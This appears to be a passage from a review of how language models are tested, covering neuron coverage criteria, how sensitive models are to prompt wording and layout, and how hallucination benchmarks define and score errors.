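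Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea more directly in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, which replicates and extends a 2020 experiment. They used DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool that rotates, blurs and otherwise alters images. They then sorted the misclassified images by whether they raised coverage, and retrained networks on each group. The two sets of networks did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures of quality. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but there was no sign of a large one.

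Coverage was also a poor guide to finding failures. Yang and colleagues report that in 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term for neuron coverage to a standard attack. The attack then produced inputs with higher coverage but became worse at fooling the network. In Yang and colleagues' own experiments, attacks that follow the network's gradients caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter.

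However, DeepHunter did find failures that the gradient attacks missed. Retraining on gradient attacks did not repair those failures, and accuracy on DeepHunter's images even fell. The researchers whose experiment Yang and colleagues replicated had attributed this to changes such as rotation and blurring, which gradient attacks cannot make. But the failures remained when Yang and colleagues limited DeepHunter to changes in contrast, brightness and individual pixels. This is a reason to use more than one testing tool, but it is not clear evidence for coverage, because the same alterations might have found the same failures without coverage guiding them.

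### Errors and harmless noise in language models

Ren and colleagues extended this work to transformers. They tested 11 configurations: neuron coverage at three thresholds, k-multisection coverage at three values of $k$, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, the covariance-based criterion NLC, its variant NLC+, and causality-aware coverage. Causality-aware coverage uses the tests to infer which neurons influence each other and measures the share of the network's real connections recovered.

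The detailed results cover three models: BERT (encoder-only), which reads a whole text at once; Llama-2 (decoder-only), which generates text; and T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder. The models were fine-tuned to sort news by topic, judge the sentiment of film reviews, recognise equivalent questions and decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some experiments also covered translation and summarisation.

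The experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors, using 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and two altered sets of the same size.

- For the error set, three attack programs changed characters or words until the model gave a different label.
- For the noise set, they made changes of the same kind but kept only texts whose label stayed the same.

In one example, a model checks whether two questions are equivalent, which they are not. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" doesn't change its answer, so the result belongs in the noise set. Misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changes the answer to "equivalent", so the result belongs in the error set.

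Adding the errors to the original texts raised Llama-2's strong activation coverage from 45% to between 62% and 68%, depending on the attack. But a misspelled word can raise coverage even when it doesn't mislead the model, because unusual inputs push neurons outside their normal ranges. Without the noise set, which measures how much of the increase comes from the misspellings alone, the results would have looked very good for coverage.

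The table gives the average increase in each score, in percentage points, first for noise and then for errors. (NLC has no upper limit, so for that row the figures are simply hundredths.)

| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder–decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection coverage, $k=100$ | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
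| Boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |
| NLC | −1.9 / −1.3 | −0.7 / −1.3 | −3.3 / −2.8 |

In decoder-only models, noise alone produced about 96% of the increase in strong activation coverage. Across all criteria and models, errors added only about 0.3 percentage points more than noise. Ren and colleagues give this figure as 0.32% in the abstract and 0.28% in the results, while their individual values average 0.23. The discrepancy hardly matters, since noise raised the scores by about 4.6 points on average and errors by about 4.8.

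The difference is small but probably real. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples, and errors raised coverage significantly more than noise in 16 of the 26 cases they could test. They could not test another seven because the scores did not change, mostly because coverage was already close to its maximum. Causality-aware coverage was the most consistent criterion, with a significant difference for all three kinds of model. Neuron coverage at the highest threshold also rose twice as much for errors as for noise in decoder-only models. But a tester cannot tell from a 22-point rise in coverage whether the new tests contain thousands of errors or none.

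The error texts may also contain more alterations than the noise texts, because attack programs target the words that most affect the model's answer and keep changing the text until the label flips. If so, some of the remaining 0.3 points would come from heavier alteration and not from the errors.

### Why NLC can fall

NLC fell for every kind of model when Ren and colleagues added tests, whether the tests were noise or errors. NLC measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, and new inputs close to the average reduce that variation. Adding tests can never reduce the share of neurons covered.

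For a single neuron, NLC is just the variance of its outputs. If two tests give outputs of 0 and 4, the mean is 2 and the variance is 4. A third test with an output of 2 reduces the variance to 2.67, while a third test with an output of 8 would raise it to 10.67. In general, if $n$ tests have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a new output $x$ lowers the variance whenever

$$|x-\mu|<\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}$$

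Ren and colleagues print the fraction upside down, but with 5,000 tests this makes no practical difference. In a large test set, any output within about one standard deviation of the mean lowers the score. Slightly altered copies of existing texts often produce such outputs.

NLC+ avoids the problem by ignoring any input that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Suppose the outputs arrive in the order 0, 4, 2. The variance reaches 4 after the second test, and NLC+ ignores the third, so the score stays at 4. In the order 0, 2, 4, each test after the first raises the variance, and the score ends at 2.67. Because the same tests can get different scores, NLC+ is a poor basis for comparing test sets.

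### Variety and class balance

Coverage did much better at measuring the variety of a test set. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with a set of the same size made by slightly altering a small sample of them, and with a larger set made the same way. A good measure of variety should score the original texts highest, then the larger altered set, then the smaller one. Coverage gave this order in 26 of 33 configurations on the classification tasks, and in 44 of 55 when translation and summarization were included (Ren and colleagues give the total as 56, but their tables contain 55).

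On Llama-2, for example, strong activation coverage was 45% for the original texts, 36% for the larger altered set and 27% for the smaller one. The larger altered set contained more texts than the original set, so coverage did not depend only on the number of texts. Most of the failures occurred with NLC and NLC+, or with neuron coverage at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.25, BERT's neuron coverage was 100% for all three sets.

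The results for class balance were similar. Ren and colleagues compared three sets: 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage ranked the sets correctly in 30 of 33 configurations. On Llama-2, doubling the number of texts from one class raised strong activation coverage from 29% to 33%, while the two-class set reached 45%.

These are real successes, but the differences were easy to detect without coverage. Most of the texts in the altered sets were near-copies of one another, which a program could detect by comparing the words. The tester could have checked class balance by counting the labels, which were already available. Coverage would be more useful if it detected variety that is not visible in the text, but these experiments do not test whether it does. They help to explain the earlier results in favour of LeCov, whose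 coverage also rose when prompts came from more categories of question.

### Coverage as a guide to new tests

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search. They started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 altered ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. If an altered text raised coverage without changing the model's answer, the program kept it to alter further. The comparison method altered the original texts at random.

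| Method | Texts that caused an error, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random alteration | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The three criteria together raised the error rate from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The abstract gives this figure, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which does not match the table. Neuron coverage alone found only 15 more errors than random alteration. If each text were an independent trial, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 50 errors, so the 15 extra errors could easily be due to chance.

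Ren and colleagues tested translation and summarization using BLEU, a score for how closely an output matches a reference text. Random changes lowered BLEU by 7.11%, and changes guided by all three criteria lowered it by 10.65%. They suggest that each criterion gives a weak signal, which becomes stronger as the search repeatedly discards unhelpful changes.

A simpler possible explanation is that the guided search alters some texts several times, while the comparison method, as Ren and colleagues describe it, alters only the original texts. A text with three changes is more likely to mislead the model than a text with one, whatever its coverage. A search that uses three criteria also keeps more texts, because a rise in any of them is enough, which could explain why the combination did best. A fairer comparison would randomly choose the same number of altered texts to keep and alter again.

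Xie and colleagues did use such a comparison for LeCov and reported a much larger gain of 26 percentage points for Llama-2-7B with real search queries. The criteria differ, since a brief spike at one token can count in LeCov but disappear in the averages that Ren and colleagues use.

LeCov's search can swap two words, an alteration that Ren and colleagues rejected because it can change the meaning completely, as when "I saw a man with a telescope" becomes "I saw a telescope with a man". Garbled questions produce unusual activations, so a search for new coverage may tend to keep them and garble them further. Some of LeCov's 26-point gain could therefore come from questions that no longer have a sensible answer. This is more plausible given the finding that harmless noise raises coverage almost as much as errors do, but nobody has checked LeCov's prompts for such questions.

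### How far the result extends

The negative result is more credible because some of the researchers who reported it had helped build DeepGauge, LUNA and LeCov, and so had more reason to hope for a positive one. The two newest criteria in the study, NLC and causality-aware coverage, had performed well in their developers' own tests, mainly on image networks. On language models, NLC did worse than the older criteria it was meant to improve on.

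The result does not settle whether coverage can help find hallucinations. All the errors came from altered characters and words, but a model can also hallucinate when asked an ordinary question. A wrong date might not show up in the share of active neurons, or it might show up more clearly than a misspelling does, since LUNA found some difference between the hidden states of true and false answers. The models are also small and old (BERT dates from 2018).

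Ren and colleagues recommend new criteria that are sensitive to errors but not to noise. RACC attempts to focus on what matters to the tester by measuring coverage of safety-related concepts instead of single neurons. Testing it with harmless noise for comparison would show whether it succeeds.

### An experiment that could decide the question

All these studies counted failing inputs or measured robustness, and none counted distinct faults. A thousand misspellings that mislead a model may all expose the same weakness. Supporters of coverage can fairly reply that it is meant to lead testers to new faults, not to more examples of a known one.

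Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a current open model on 50 false statements about unrelated subjects, such as a wrong boiling point and a wrong date for a treaty, so that they know these faults in advance. They would then draw several hundred sets of 500 questions from a large pool, each with the same mix of subjects and question lengths, and count how many of the 50 faults each set exposes. If the sets with higher coverage exposed more faults, coverage would be a useful measure in addition to a set's size and visible variety.

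The experiment would also need a baseline that uses only the text, such as a program that picks the 500 most dissimilar questions. If that program found as many faults as selection by coverage, testers would have no reason to record activations. Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, so researchers would have to repeat the test with mistakes the model already makes. People would first have to check the answers and group the mistakes by cause.

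## Is sensitivity to wording a fault of the model or of the test?

If a model answers a question correctly and then fails a reworded version, the model may be sensitive to the wording. But the rewording may also have changed the question's meaning, or the marking program may have rejected a correct answer because of its form. Researchers have reported very large effects of wording since 2023, and they disagree about how much comes from the models and how much from the tests.

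### Harmless, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

A model can do well on one kind of robustness and badly on another. Robustness to harmless changes means handling the paraphrases, typing errors and different layouts that ordinary users produce. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs unlike the training data, and adversarial robustness concerns inputs deliberately altered to cause errors.

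Out-of-distribution robustness is hard to define for language models. A tester of a digit classifier can compare a new image with the 60,000 training images, but developers of language models rarely publish their training data, so a tester usually can't tell whether an input differs from it. For DecodingTrust, Wang and colleagues rewrote film reviews in Shakespearean English, which is rare in reviews, but training data drawn from much of the web almost certainly includes Shakespeare. They also asked about events after the end of training. Those questions are more likely to fall outside the training data, but they test for hallucination as much as for robustness.

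The best-known adversarial test for language classification is AdvGLUE, which researchers released in 2021. They applied 14 methods of altering text to tasks from an older benchmark, such as judging sentiment. The methods misspell words, substitute near-synonyms or rearrange sentences, and keep the versions that make a model change its label. The researchers found that about 90% of the examples generated this way either changed the meaning or misled human readers too, so they had people filter them.

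Accuracy on such a set understates the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the search keeps only the failures. If each alteration has a 3% chance of changing the label, and the search tries 50 independent alterations per text, it will find one that changes the label for 78% of texts. A longer search would make the same model look worse. The dispute about whether to blame the model or the test mostly concerns harmless changes, which testers don't select for their effect on the model.

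### Average, spread and worst case

Suppose a tester writes each of $N$ questions in $M$ wordings. Let $s_{i,m}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly in wording $m$, and 0 if it doesn't, so that the accuracy on one wording is $A_m=\frac1N\sum_i s_{i,m}$. The tester can then calculate

$$\text{mean}=\frac1M\sum_m A_m,\qquad \text{spread}=\max_m A_m-\min_m A_m,\qquad \text{worst case}=\frac1N\sum_i\min_m s_{i,m}$$

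The worst case is the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives this formula and the one for the mean. The definition of spread comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023).

The three measures can differ greatly. The table shows possible results for 100 questions, each asked in ten wordings. The model's accuracy is 90% on every wording, except in the last row, where 90% is the average across wordings.

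| How the errors fall | Mean | Spread | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten questions fail in every wording | 90% | 0 points | 90% |
| Each wording fails on a different ten questions | 90% | 0 points | 0% |
| Every answer has an independent 90% chance of being right | about 90% | about 9 points | about 35% |

The mean and spread do not distinguish the first two models, but a user could rely on the first for 90 of the questions and on the second for none. In the last row, wording has no effect. Chance alone produces the spread and the low worst case, so a tester would get similar results by asking each question ten times in the same words.

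Spread and worst case also depend on how many wordings the tester tries, because adding wordings can only raise the spread and lower the worst case. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 layouts would raise the spread by at least five points on about 17% of their tasks.

A score with the "worst" prompt can come from using one bad wording for the whole test or from choosing the worst wording separately for each question, which can give a much lower score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored as low as 9.38% with the worst prompt, 45.48 points below its score with the best. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how "worst" was defined.

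### Layout and school mathematics

Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, such as spacing, capitalization, the punctuation after a label, or the numbering of options. They tested models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten randomly chosen layouts for each. The median spread across layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. With 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

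When a model had to sort short passages into four kinds of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Layout could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, there was about a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points with a different layout. No layout was best for every model, so testers could not solve the problem by agreeing on one.

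In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the content of the questions. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For a second test, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

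| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing the numbers in problems lowered scores more than changing the names, and they suggest that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They also raise the possibility that some of the original problems were in the training data, in which case part of the drop would be due to memorisation.

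The drops in the third column are also statistically uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact, and they concede that the drops are not significant under the assumptions of their critics, Ivanova and colleagues. For example, Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, but with only 100 original problems, the 95% interval around 88% extends about 6.4 points either way and so includes 82.1%.

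The effect of irrelevant clauses is much stronger evidence of a fault in the models. GPT-4o's 32-point drop is far too large to be sampling error. Several models did no better even when Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the extra clause, in the prompt.

### Rigid marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how the tests are scored. Many multiple-choice tests count whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability as the next token as the model's answer, without reading what the model would write. But a model that is about to write "The correct option is B" may give all four letters a tiny probability, and the most probable of the four may not be B.

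Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions for each. They marked the answers with the usual automatic rules and with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini marked the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

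The paper also states that Gemma-2's accuracy still varied by 17 points with the judge. That cannot be right, because 12 scores with a range of 17 points must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, which is higher than the one reported. A range of 1.7 points would fit, so the decimal point may be misplaced.

The ranking of models also became more stable. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between two versions of the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual marking program already recognises equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The correlation there was 0.96 with either method, which supports the claim that bad marking rules caused the instability elsewhere.

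Some results from Sclar and colleagues support this. When they required the output to begin with the exact expected answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. For the Falcon models, accuracy correlated almost perfectly with how often the output was a valid option, so the layout mostly affected whether the model gave a usable answer. On the stereotype task, the marking rule changed which layout scored higher. When they compared probabilities, the layout with colons scored 4.3% and the layout without them scored 82.6%. With exact matching, the scores were 61.2% and 33.2%.

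### What better marking leaves unexplained

Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to all 12 versions of 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. The other 27% got both right and wrong answers, though they describe this variation as minimal. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, only 52% got the same verdict every time.

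Stable averages can hide these changes. If a new version of the instructions turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same. The changes matter little to a researcher who wants an average score, but a user who asks one question could get a different answer because the instructions were worded differently. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, although Hua and colleagues reduced this variation by always taking the most probable token.

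Better marking also improved the rankings less on GPQA Diamond, where the correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Even with perfect marking, models with similar scores can easily swap ranks.

The experiment's 12 versions varied the instructions and the form of the answer but not the question itself, so they provide no evidence about other changes in wording, such as typing errors or irrelevant clauses. A more lenient judge would still have marked o1-mini's answer to the kiwi problem wrong, because 185 is the wrong number in any format.

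Some altered questions are ambiguous, however. One GSM-NoOp problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyers intend to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think that it affects the answer. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that three methods of solving variants of such problems failed identically on some of them, and proposes giving these to people to find out whether the questions or the model caused the failures.

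A control can help isolate the cause of a drop in accuracy. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of GSM-NoOp that adds neutral filler to other copies of the same problems. Filler without digits had no measurable effect on accuracy, so the extra length was not the cause. When the models wrote out their reasoning, filler containing a number lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, and the irrelevant clauses lowered it by about twice as much. Models therefore seem to have some trouble with any stray number, and more trouble if the number looks relevant.

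### Which weaknesses remain in newer models

The simplest distractions seem to affect strong models much less than they once did. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports tests on the same 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues used, with seven types of change applied at increasing strength. Performance collapsed under added distracting context only for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models also handled most changes of format and wording.

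*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy drops when the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks are altered. The table gives the largest drop in each category of alteration, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks. Padding means spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

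| Model | Typing errors and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding, the change most similar to those Sclar and colleagues studied, had little effect on the two commercial models but a very large effect on the smallest Llama. Paraphrases did little harm to most models, which fits the results of Hua and colleagues. GPT-5 was an exception, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with as little reasoning as possible, so it might do better in normal use. They point out that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which may have made the questions tidier and easier.

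Typing errors and similar changes lowered the performance of all four models by similar amounts. A language model judged samples of every kind of change, and three experts checked the kinds most likely to alter the meaning. In 99.8% of the cases they judged, the altered question kept all the crucial information. Missing information is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop in performance.

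The table still overstates the effect of a typical typing error, because it reports the worst change in each category. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from typing errors alone. Its average drop over three of the most harmful word-level changes was 2.8 points. Writing out its reasoning made the model more accurate but reduced this drop only to 2.4 points.

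Romanou and colleagues also calculate what share of the variation in correctness comes from wording. For each question, they take the variance of the results across wordings, average it over the questions, and divide by the total variance. In the example with ten wordings, the share is 0% if the model always fails the same ten questions and 100% if it fails a different ten with each wording. They found that wording accounts for roughly half of the variation for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

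These shares include ordinary variation between runs, because each wording was run only once. In the last row of the earlier example, where wording has no effect, the formula would still attribute about 90% of the variance to wording. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are upper bounds. Their finding that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases has a similar weakness, since the ranking changes even if only two nearly tied models swap places.

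According to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a model's answers to multiple-choice questions can be stable when testers paraphrase the question but unstable when they reorder the options. Prompt changes had the largest effects on questions about values and political beliefs. These questions have no correct answer, so a changed answer shows that the model's stated opinion is unstable but doesn't show that either answer is wrong.

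### Long tasks and tools

Agents add more places where a change in wording can cause errors. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task and divided their accuracy on the paraphrases by their accuracy on the originals, capping the score at 1. An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.9. The latest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were generally slightly better than earlier ones, but many models remained sensitive to rewording.

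The cap slightly exaggerates fragility. Even if the wording has no real effect, chance will put some agents below 1, while agents that do better by luck can't score above 1. This exaggeration could be noticeable on the 26 τ-bench tasks.

They did check for one fault in the test itself, bad answer keys. Dropping the faulty τ-bench tasks raised accuracy significantly and made the agents' confidence match their results better, but did not reliably improve robustness. The bad keys had made the agents look less capable than they were, but apparently don't explain the agents' sensitivity to rewording.

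Changes to a tool's output can do more damage. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) tests tool-calling agents on 15,456 altered tasks. Success dropped sharply even for agents that did well on the unaltered tasks, especially when testers changed the tools' outputs. This seems to conflict with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that most models cope well with tool failures. The difference may arise because an agent can recognize an error message or a timeout as a reason to try again, while an altered output may look normal.

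A test that alters tool outputs is fair only if the agent has a way to recover, such as a second tool or an obvious inconsistency. If a tool returns the wrong price and the agent has no other source, repeating that price is not a failure of reasoning. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) includes a clear case in which the first tool call times out and the agent can recover by calling the tool again.

### Separating faults of the model from faults of the test

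Each of the other explanations for a changed result needs its own control.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The marking program rejects a correct answer because of its form | Have people, or a judge model that people have checked, re-mark the answers |
| The change altered the meaning | Give both versions to people |
| Answers vary between runs | Run the original wording as often as the altered ones |
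| The altered question is longer | Add neutral text of the same length to another copy |
| The model has memorised the original | Write new questions |
| The answer key is wrong | Check the key before comparing wordings |
| The tester reports the worst of many attempts | Choose the wordings in advance and report how many there are |

*TypedBench* (2026) follows several of these rules. It fixes all the wordings before testing and includes five paraphrases written by people. It reports the median and range for harmless wordings and a separate result for each wording meant to mislead. It also changes the order of the options.

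It also includes a control that swaps the descriptions of the options. A robustness test needs some changes like this, which should alter the answer. Otherwise it will reward models that ignore part of the prompt, because their answers stay the same when that part changes.

An invented example shows how much the controls can matter. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, but 140 of those answers become wrong when a tester rewords the questions. People re-mark the 140 and find that 50 are correct answers in an unexpected form and another 20 belong to questions whose meaning changed, which leaves 70 real errors. The tester then repeats the original questions unchanged, and 45 of the 900 right answers become wrong, even after the same re-marking. Only about 25 of the original 140 changes are evidence that the new wording misled the model. The other 45 errors are still the model's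 fault, but they come from inconsistency between runs, so teaching the model to handle paraphrases would not fix them.

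## Can a test decide what counts as a hallucination?

To catch a hallucination, a tester has to compare an answer with something outside it, and researchers disagree about what that should be.

Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, use the world as the standard and count any false information that a model outputs. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* also counts fluent text that is logically inconsistent. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object that testing an answer against the world measures factuality, which they consider a separate problem. They reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to. A hallucination is intrinsic if it conflicts with the prompt, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data. (In the older usage, "extrinsic" meant only that the given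 source could not confirm the statement.)

Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and in late 2024 somebody asks it where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model answers Tokyo, which hosted the Games in 2021, although Paris hosted them in 2024. The table compares this answer with three variations. Every row except the second comes from examples by Bang and colleagues.

| Answer | False about the world? | Conflicts with a text in the prompt? | Lacks support in the training data? |
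|---|---|---|---|
| "Tokyo", with no text in the prompt | Yes | No text to check | No |
| "Tokyo", with an article on the 2024 Paris Games in the prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Paris", when the user asks where a given text places the 2024 Games and the text has Cape Town | No | Yes | No |
| A description of Storyhouse, an invented Hong Kong bookshop | Yes | No text to check | Yes |

Bang and colleagues separate these cases partly because they need different remedies. A developer can fix the first answer by giving the model newer documents, but fixing the bookshop answer requires a model that can detect when it has no information on the subject.

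Under the training-data definition, a model that repeats a myth from its training data is not hallucinating. Bang and colleagues accept this awkward consequence. The definition is also hard to apply, because most developers don't publish their training data. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and they draw their questions from it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes this as a documented approximation. *Innovation* (2026) discusses a stricter mathematical version, in which a fact is anything contained in the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

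### Failed code

The definition also determines whether a failed program is a hallucination. Most code makes no claim about the world, so an ordinary bug is neither true nor false. A call to a library function that doesn't exist is closer to a falsehood, because it presupposes that the function exists. A comment that misdescribes the code is false. But if a hallucination is any output inconsistent with the prompt, almost every program that fails to do what the user asked would count, and the word would mean little more than "bug".

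*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which are one kind of error. This convention seems more useful. Unlike Song and colleagues in LUNA, a tester who followed it would count most failed programs as ordinary errors and report invented functions and false comments separately.

### Questions with fixed answers

For several years the usual test was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions. The most common version uses listed answers instead of having the model write its own. The tester adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the words of each answer and takes the answer with the highest total as the model's choice.

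Bang and colleagues let Llama-3.1-405B answer freely and examined the questions it had failed under this rule. More than 200 of its answers to these questions, about a quarter of the test, may have been factually correct. Asked what "WIKI" stands for, Llama explained that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki", but the reference answer was that it doesn't stand for anything. Some reference answers were effectively refusals, such as "I have no comment". Several of these researchers worked at Meta, which makes Llama, so they were not neutral judges of its answers, but anyone can check the faulty reference answers. TruthfulQA also mostly tests whether models repeat human falsehoods, which are not hallucinations under Bang and colleagues' definition.

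Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid ambiguity in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each meant to have a single answer that will not change. Two people answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only the questions on which they agreed. ChatGPT compares a model's response with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A false answer is graded incorrect even if the model hedges. For example, if a question asks which footballer scored and the answer is Wout Weghorst, a response that names him but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect.

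To check SimpleQA, a third person answered 1,000 of its questions, and ChatGPT marked 56 of the answers wrong. Fifteen of these were right, 13 were the person's own mistakes, and 28 exposed faults in the questions. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. In one case, two reputable websites disagreed about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. A model that gave the other site's date would be marked wrong, although its training data might well support that answer.

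*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) revises SimpleQA, with 1,000 filtered and corrected questions and improved instructions for the grader. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test, in which the questions reflect the interests of many users and Wikipedia supports the answers.

None of these tests estimates how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. SimpleQA's question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, and the FACTS questions were also filtered to keep the difficult ones.

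### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography may contain 30 claims, of which 27 are true, so a single verdict on the whole text tells a reader little. FActScore, from 2023, splits a biography into small claims and reports the share that a reference supports. This rewards short answers, since a model can score 100% with one safe claim. Its successors SAFE and VeriScore therefore also measure how much the model states. If an answer contains $C$ claims and the reference supports $S$ of them, then

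$$P=\frac{S}{C},\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

where $K$ is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. With $K=32$, an answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 has a precision $P$ of 0.8, a recall $R_K$ of 0.5 and an $F_1$ of 0.62. An answer consisting of one supported claim has perfect precision but an $F_1$ of only 0.06.

HalluLens applies this method to 250 prompts based on Wikipedia pages. A language model extracts the claims, a search program finds the five passages most similar to each claim, and the same language model checks whether those passages support the claim. Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 65%, and the larger Claude 3 Sonnet had 57%. But Sonnet's answers contained more supported facts, and both models had an $F_1$ of about 58.5%.

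The sources a test checks claims against determine which definition of hallucination it applies. SAFE searches the internet, so it comes as close as it can to measuring whether claims are true. Bang and colleagues chose to search only Wikipedia, as a stand-in for the training data. In both cases, a claim marked unsupported may still be true, because the search can miss the passage that confirms it.

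The hallucination rate also depends on whether a test counts statements or answers. If every answer contains 20 statements and one of them is false, 5% of the statements are hallucinations, but 100% of the answers contain one. HaluEval 2.0, another benchmark, reports both rates.

### Summaries and other answers from a source

When a model summarises an article, the tester can check the summary against the article. Vectara's leaderboard gives models news articles to summarise and uses a classifier trained for the purpose to check whether each summary is consistent with its article. By December 2024 many leading models had hallucination rates below 5%, though some very small models exceeded 25%. RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on retrieved documents, instead relies on people, who marked the individual hallucinated words.

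These low rates partly reflect easy sources. FaithEval gives models documents that lack the answer, contradict each other or contain false statements. Models often fall back on common knowledge when a document contradicts it, and FaithEval marks the resulting answer wrong even if it is true. This scoring makes sense for a company that wants a model to report what its contracts say, but less sense for a user who wants to hear that a document is mistaken.

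### How far the rates differ

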